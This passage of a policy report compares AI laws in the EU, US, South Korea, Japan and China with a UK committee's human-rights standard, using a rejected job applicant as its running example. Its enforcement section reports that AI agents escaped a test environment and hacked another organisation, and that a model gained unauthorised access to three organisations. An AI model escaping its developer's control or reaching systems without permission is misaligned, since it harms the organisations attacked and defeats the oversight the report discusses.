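She could get more from the EU's data protection law, which already applies. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had actually used her data. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see. This partly answers the solicitor Ravi Naik's complaint that companies in British cases refuse to explain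 their systems.

EU data protection law also still restricts significant decisions made by software alone, a restriction the UK relaxed in 2026. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the CV program's scores would still be automated decisions if a recruiter nearly always followed them. If the restriction applied, the applicant could ask for a human to reconsider her case, and a breach could entitle her to compensation for any damage she could prove.

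To claim discrimination, she would rely on EU equality law, which shifts the burden of proof much as the UK's Equality Act does, so she would again need the supermarket's figures. In Meister (2012), the Court of Justice said that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it. The ruling would help her, but it falls far short of a right to see how many men and women passed.

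The Act could help here indirectly. The vendor would have documents about how it looked for bias, and national equality bodies could see them. If the documents did not settle the matter, such a body could ask the market authority to arrange a technical test. That test might involve running matched CVs through the program, but the applicant could not insist on it.

The EU considered going further with an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. New product liability rules, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

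A British applicant to a supermarket in Leeds gets none of these rights from the Act. She might still benefit if the vendor also sells its program in the EU, since testing one version would be cheaper than maintaining two.

### Is product safety law the right tool?

The Act works like the rules for toys and machinery. The manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, marks it and sells it across the EU, and the authorities deal with products that turn out to be dangerous. An important advantage over lawsuits is that the duties begin before anyone is harmed and don't depend on a victim discovering the harm. But the law deals mainly with the manufacturer and the regulator, and gives the person harmed only a small role.

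Legal scholars disagree about how well the Act's approach suits human rights. Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University sees the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights law that may create a new "human rights risk-based approach", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). She proposes ways to put that approach into practice, which suggests she thinks it can work, but not automatically.

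Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung are more sceptical in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge handbook. They argue that the Act leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers, without adequate oversight or redress, and may deliver much less than it promises. Yeung, a well-known critic of the Act, was the committee's special adviser, but her view does not show what the members concluded.

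Vendors assess their own CV-screening programs, but the Act does not specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. By contrast, a safety standard can specify how hot the outside of a toaster may get, and any competent laboratory will get the same measurement. If a CV-screening program passes 30% of men and 20% of similarly qualified women, one vendor might treat the gap as a serious fault and another might attribute it to the applicants. The second vendor could sign the declaration in good faith, and nobody outside the company would have to check.

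The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found a related problem in a December 2025 report based on interviews with people who develop, use or study high-risk AI. Many of the organisations knew how to check for privacy and technical problems but had little idea how to assess risks to other rights. Better guidance could help with this, and the postponement gives companies more time to learn. The Omnibus also gave companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should make it easier to test for racial discrimination, because ethnicity is among the data EU law protects most strictly.

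Self-assessment also has a reasonable defence, because a regulator that doesn't have to approve every recruitment tool has more time to investigate the products that cause trouble. The threat of a fine may be enough to make a large company comply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking a ban, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties, whichever is higher in each case. But the threat works only if someone is likely to discover the breach, and bias is hard to detect from a shortlist alone.

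The exemptions are harder to defend on human rights grounds because they weaken protection for suspects and asylum seekers. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. It covers police and migration authorities, but they register their high-risk systems in a section of the database that the public can't see. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't extend to border control, where the Act classifies lie detectors as high-risk but allows them.

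Police in the EU will nevertheless face some restrictions that British forces do not. They can use live face recognition only if a national law permits it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance except in emergencies. That would make it very hard to scan a shopping street for everyone on a long general watchlist. For high-risk face recognition, two people must normally check a match separately before anyone acts on it, although a country can waive this for the police if it considers the rule disproportionate. British inspectors found that some investigators had acted on matches with too little corroboration, so a second check could prevent some mistakes.

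The Act's rules on retrospective searches are weaker than they first appear. Police need authorisation to search for a suspect, except when they are making an initial identification from facts directly linked to the crime. Running a burglar's face from a video doorbell through a police database would probably fall within that exception. Durham's HART tool might also have fallen outside the Act's ban on predicting crime, because the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and HART used suspects' criminal records.

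### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained powers over foundation models in August 2026 and began using them that month. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Several AI companies had disclosed security incidents weeks earlier. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

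Constantin (2026), summarising a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Act has a clear advantage over the UK's arrangements here, because AISI can only ask again if it finds a company's answers inadequate, whereas the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect information.

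Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. For a developer with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be:

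€50 billion × 0.03 = €1.5 billion

However, a legal power does not guarantee fast access. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI often tests models before release without any legal power. The EU's enforcement powers were five weeks old when that report appeared, so it is better evidence of how the regime started than of how it will work in a few years.

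Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission also faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some supporting institutions are still very new. The Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together businesses and civil society groups, elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

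The EU AI Act may not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers both incidents, because both happened during tests.

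The exclusion's plain wording supports that argument. The EU had a sensible reason for the exclusion, since a university or a start-up should be able to experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. One is that the developer of a very powerful model must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be the same argument.

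The other, weaker reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked another organisation's computers. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company meant its agents to leave the test environment. Still, it would be strange if a developer had fewer duties because it had lost control of the test.

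Much also depends on which models were involved. If a company had already released one in the EU, it would be harder to argue that the test took place before the model went on the market. The lawyers' case is stronger if the model was purely internal. Either company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so a final answer could take years.

The dispute matters to Sobel's verdict because he called for protections covering the whole AI lifecycle. If the lawyers are right, a company can train and test a dangerous model indefinitely, and most of the Act will not apply until the company decides to release it. The Act would then miss the stage when the most serious incidents of 2026 happened. If the Commission is right, the EU already legally requires developers to control that risk and can fine them for neglecting it, while the UK has neither the requirement nor the power to fine.

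## Do laws in the United States, China, South Korea and Japan meet the standard?

Sobel's verdict covers every country, but the committee heard very little about the law in America or Asia. The comparison in this section tests his worldwide claim rather than summarizing the committee's findings.

At the first hearing, the Labour MP Peter Swallow told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people saw the EU as more averse to risk than the US, with the UK somewhere in the middle, and asked how the UK compared on human rights. Ravi Naik replied by holding up a colour-coded table of UK laws, with a lot of red for bad. Neither he nor David Leslie discussed American or Asian law. Lord Alton brought up the camera surveillance of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang as an example of abuse, not regulation.

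Sarah Kiden came closest to comparing countries when she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK and Singapore were "more pro-innovation" and China "more prescriptive", and that the African Union was combining ideas from several regions. Kanishka Narayan mentioned South Korea to the committee only as a country he had visited, although South Korea's AI law had come into force a month earlier.

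The harshest remarks were about the US. Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an executive order required companies to remove measures against bias. She called what Silicon Valley now had to build "arguably directly contrary to British democratic liberal values and human rights". The order, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is narrower than she suggested. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, so a company with no federal customers can ignore it. But a developer that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its customers.

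### United States: the frontier laws

The US has no general federal law on AI. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a law review article about South Korea, describes the American approach as largely specific to sectors or contexts. However, three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The details below about New York and Illinois come from two 2026 articles, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

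| Law | Starts | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

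Only California's law was in force in early December 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most leading American developers are based in California or sell there, so the law has some effect nationwide.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A CV-screening program that wrongly rejected a million women would not count, because it would not kill or injure anyone or damage property.

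The law does address one of the committee's concerns, that AI systems could evade human control. Developers must explain how they assess that risk, and they can't make false statements about it. But no official has to approve a model before its release. New York's legislature came closer to such a rule in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later removed that ban.

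The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which for a developer with revenue of $500 million is:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

The EU's maximum fine for breaching its foundation model rules would be at least 3% of the same developer's turnover. A developer might still comply with the Californian law to protect its reputation, and journalists and former employees can hold it to the framework it publishes.

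### United States: hiring and other decisions about people

A different Illinois law would be more useful to an applicant rejected in Chicago. Since January 2026, it has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and banned them from using it in a way that has the effect of discriminating. It also bans them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. The ban on discriminatory effects applies whether or not a human read the applicant's CV, so she avoids the problem she would have under UK data protection law.

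New York City goes further on statistics. An employer that relies heavily on automated hiring software must have it audited for bias every year and publish the results by sex and ethnicity. The audit reports an "impact ratio", the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. For a program that passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is:

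20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The rejected applicant in Britain can't get these figures. The city's law doesn't require the employer to fix a low ratio, but if she had the published number, she could take it to a lawyer.

Few employers publish an audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audits, or about 5%. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough role to need an audit. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the rule. The state comptroller later found that the city's enforcement was also weak. City officials had found one problem at 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

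In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI discrimination, but that law never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The legislature delayed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, but still requires notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review.

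California's privacy regulator has also written rules for automated decisions, including those about hiring. From 1 January 2027, businesses must notify people beforehand and let them either opt out or appeal to a human. The American position will therefore improve noticeably within a month of the date used here, at least in a few states.

The applicant may also be able to sue the company that made the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform Workday and sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim. The court has not found that the software discriminates, but the case has gone further than a similar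 claim against a vendor probably would in Britain.

In April 2025, however, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", the American term for indirect discrimination. Individuals can still sue, but an applicant who can't afford a lawyer is now less likely to get help from a federal agency.

### Washington and the states

Trump also wants fewer state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the order singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an Act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any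 form of robust regulation".

Several bills in Congress would bring the country closer to the committee's standard, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could not release its model.
- Senator Ed Markey proposed independent bias audits, before and after release, for algorithms used in decisions such as hiring.
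- The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence.

Congress has passed one relevant law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This deals with much of Glitch's complaint about redress, because a victim doesn't have to go to court to get an image removed.

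### South Korea: a broad law with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Park calls it the world's first fully implemented law of its kind, because it applies to AI across the economy and the EU's law was still being phased in. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Act aims to make the country more competitive and build public trust as well as protect human rights.

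The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, loans, healthcare, transport, energy and some police work. A company that provides such a system must have a plan to manage its risks, have people oversee it, keep records of its safety measures and be able to explain the main reasons for its results as far as is technically possible. It should also try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, though this is closer to encouragement than a duty. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies must also tell users when a product uses generative AI and label deepfakes.

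The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about £15,000, which a supermarket chain could take in sales in a few minutes. The government also promised at least a year of guidance before fining anyone, so no company will pay a fine before late January 2027.

Companies and campaigners both dislike South Korea's AI law. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the law's definitions are so broad that they cover ordinary tools, and that it makes firms file reports instead of checking how well their systems perform. The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet (2025) objects to weak penalties, inadequate remedies for the people affected and the exemption for defence and national security. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that when the government published its detailed rules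 in draft, campaigners called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would make Korean AI less competitive.

Both complaints can be right. A vendor might spend months documenting its CV program without making it fairer, and a rejected applicant might never benefit from the documents. Measuring performance, as ITIF prefers, would suit her well if the measurements included how many men and women the program passed.

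Another weakness of the Act for her is that most of the duties fall on the vendor when an employer buys hiring software for its own use, because the government interprets the employer as a "user" of AI and not an AI business. In Britain, by contrast, most of the duties fall on the employer.

She would get more help from South Korea's data protection law. Since March 2024, it has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and refuse one that significantly affects their rights. As in Britain, these rights don't apply if a human was genuinely involved. The country's data protection regulator is independent and has shown it can act quickly. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped offering its app for download in South Korea after the regulator raised concerns about how the app handled personal data.

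### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act mainly encourages AI research and use. It created a national AI headquarters led by the Prime Minister and required a national plan. It contains no list of high-risk uses, no bans and no fines.

Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then give advice. It used this softer approach with X in January 2026, when ministers asked the company to improve its safeguards after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women. X had reason to listen because several other governments were also investigating it, and some could fine it. A less well-known company selling CV software might feel less pressure.

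Japan's older laws still apply, and regulators have already used them in a case much like the CV program. In 2019 the job site Rikunabi was using students' browsing history to predict how likely each was to turn down a job offer, and selling the scores to employers. Nearly 8,000 students had not given valid consent. The data protection regulator ordered improvements, and the company shut the service down.

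That case supports the Japanese government's belief that existing law and public embarrassment can achieve a lot. But the regulator acted because the company had mishandled consent. If every student had given valid consent, the scores could have been unfair to women without breaking the same rule. Japan also doesn't give people a general right to an explanation or human review of an automated decision, so a rejected applicant in Tokyo would have fewer ways to challenge the decision than one in Leeds.

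### China: strict control of companies

China has no single AI law, but it has more binding rules on AI than most countries. BSR's *AI Regulation, Governance and the Role of Human Rights*, from a group that advises companies on social issues, describes national regulations for particular applications such as generative AI and face recognition. The main ones are:

| Rules | In force | What companies must do |
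|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let people switch off personalised recommendations, and not design algorithms that get people addicted |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Prevent discrimination in training data, and keep banned content out of the results |
| Face recognition | June 2025 | Offer another way to prove identity where one would work |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video |

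China also requires companies to register a generative AI service before launch if it is open to the public and could influence public opinion. More than 300 services had registered by early 2025. Of the countries considered here, this is the closest any comes to requiring prior approval. Companies must test their models before registering, and the technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The standard lists content that goes against "core socialist values" first and discrimination second.

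Chinese law can protect people from companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou after it told season ticket holders they would need to scan their faces to get in. The courts ordered the park to delete his face data and pay him about 1,000 yuan (a little over £100). A national privacy law that took effect in November 2021 added a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on someone, and a right to refuse a decision made by software alone.

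People have far less protection against the state. Government bodies must follow the privacy law, but they don't have to notify people if doing so would interfere with their official duties. The law also allows cameras in public places for public security. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang. The app flagged people for officers to investigate because of lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity or rarely using their front door. A person flagged by the app could not ask an independent court to decide whether the police had acted lawfully, as Ed Bridges did in Wales.

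The Cyberspace Administration of China can take an AI service offline, which no British regulator can do to most AI products. But it answers to the Communist Party, so it has no reason to protect people from the Party. A strong regulator can make the government more powerful without changing people's rights against it. The committee asked for an independent body, and China's regulator falls short mainly because it is not independent.

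Chinese rules can also affect people in Britain. James Drayson, who runs the British company Locai Labs, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that openly available Chinese models are trained to align with the Party's values. His company had retrained one and cut censorship from 50% to 10% on its own benchmark. It also sells the retrained product, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. But a vendor in Leeds that built its program on such a model would probably inherit some of the censorship without knowing it.

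China's example also weakens one argument against regulation. Leslie told the committee that people in the technology industry use the race with China as a reason to remove reasonable rules. Chinese companies have to register services, filter content and label what their models produce, yet they make the best openly available models in the world. Although rules on content may burden developers less than the committee's proposals would, regulation hasn't stopped China from competing.

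### Six legal systems against seven tests

The table covers law in force on 5 December 2026, because Sobel's verdict was about "current" approaches. State laws count towards the US results. General data protection law counts only towards the last three tests, and test 4 excludes medical devices, which most countries already check before sale. A country partly meets test 3 if it bans at least one of the four kinds of AI the committee wants banned.

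| Test | UK | EU | US | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duties on developers as well as deployers | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly |
| 2. Obligations graded by risk | Not met | Partly | Partly | Met | Not met | Partly |
| 3. Bans | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly |
| 4. Approval before high-risk use | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly |
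| 5. Notice and explanation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly |
| 6. A usable remedy with real human review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly |
| 7. An independent regulator | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met |

Many of these marks are open to argument. The reasons for the contested ones are:

- **Test 1.** The EU's current duties cover developers of foundation models, California's cover frontier developers, and China's mainly cover services open to the public. South Korea reaches more developers but leaves out many employers that use AI. The UK will punish developers of tools for making sexual images of children, but has no wider duty to prevent harm.
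- **Test 2.** South Korea meets this test because the law does put heavier duties on riskier systems, even though the fines are tiny. The EU's duties for high-risk uses haven't started. California looks at a developer's size and computing power but not at what people use the model for. China is strictest about services that could sway public opinion, which is more of a risk to the government than to the public.
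- **Test 3.** The EU bans several harmful uses. Texas bans AI designed to manipulate people into harming themselves, and China bans addictive algorithms. None of the six bans superintelligence.
- **Test 4.** China makes companies register some chatbots before launch but doesn't require approval for hiring software, so it meets only part of the test.
- **Test 5.** The British and South Korean rights to an explanation apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. American applicants depend on where they live. The EU's existing data law fills some of the gap until 2027. In China, officials can withhold notice.
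- **Test 6.** People can challenge some decisions in every country, but Japan has no specific right to human review of an automated one. China's mark is for claims against companies. It would be "not met" for claims against the police.
- **Test 7.** Britain, South Korea and Japan have independent data regulators, but those regulators can't test and withdraw every kind of AI. The EU's strongest powers cover foundation models. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, but Trump's dismissal of two commissioners in 2025 raised doubts about its independence.

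The US column is scored most generously because it combines the best laws from California, Illinois, New York City and Texas, although no one lives under all of them. An applicant in Alabama is protected by federal discrimination law and the Federal Trade Commission, but by almost nothing else in the table. If only federal law counted, the US would partly meet the last two tests and fail the other five, a worse result than the UK's.

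Adding up the marks would be a mistake. With one point for "met" and half a point for "partly", the EU, the US, South Korea and China would each score 3 out of 7, the UK 1.5 and Japan 0.5. Hardly anyone who cares about human rights would rather face Chinese police than British police, or thinks that people in China have six times as much protection as people in Japan. The tests measure laws on AI, but whether those laws protect anyone also depends on courts, elections and a free press, which a British committee could reasonably take for granted when writing proposals for Britain.

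On a strict reading, all six legal systems fail, and only South Korea fully meets even one test. Because the EU has 27 members, the six systems cover 32 countries, about a sixth of the UN's members. The table leaves out Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which have also brought in general AI laws in 2026. But the EU and South Korea were among the most likely to pass, so their failure is stronger evidence for the committee's verdict than the number of countries suggests.

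The EU will meet more of the standard when its high-risk duties start in December 2027, but it will still not meet the requirement for prior approval.

### What a worldwide index shows

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, published a bigger comparison in 2024, the first *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Researchers in 138 countries answered the same questions about 19 topics, including bias, privacy, workers' rights and access to a remedy. For each topic, they looked for government policies and laws, action to put them into practice, and work by universities, companies and campaigners. The index turned the answers into a score out of 100.

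The Netherlands came first with about 86, followed by Germany with about 83. Two-thirds of the countries scored below 25. This supports a weaker claim than Sobel's, namely that most of the world has done very little to protect people's rights from AI.

Whether the index supports the verdict that no country regulates AI adequately depends on the pass mark. Every country in it fails at 90, but the Netherlands and Germany pass at 80. The index doesn't set a pass mark because it is designed for comparing countries, not for judging which have done enough.

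The evidence is also old, because researchers gathered it between November 2021 and November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and before South Korea, Japan or California had passed the laws described here. The Netherlands therefore ranked first without the AI Act, which now looks like Europe's main achievement. And the index gives credit for activities such as publishing a strategy or running a research programme, which may do little for someone rejected for a job by CV-screening software.

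The Dutch result is a particularly good reason for caution. In the years before the index, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Naik told the committee that the data protection regulator had exposed flaws in the system. The scandal may have helped the country's score, because officials responded by creating a public register of algorithms and a new body to supervise them.

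Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* (2024) gave 72 countries a score out of 100, based on 21 questions about internet access, censorship and users' rights. Iceland came top with 94, and China was joint last with 9. The index isn't about AI law, and a country could do well on it while letting employers use any software they liked. But it separates China from the EU far more sharply than a count of AI rules does, because it covers what happens to people who criticise the government online, which the seven tests miss.
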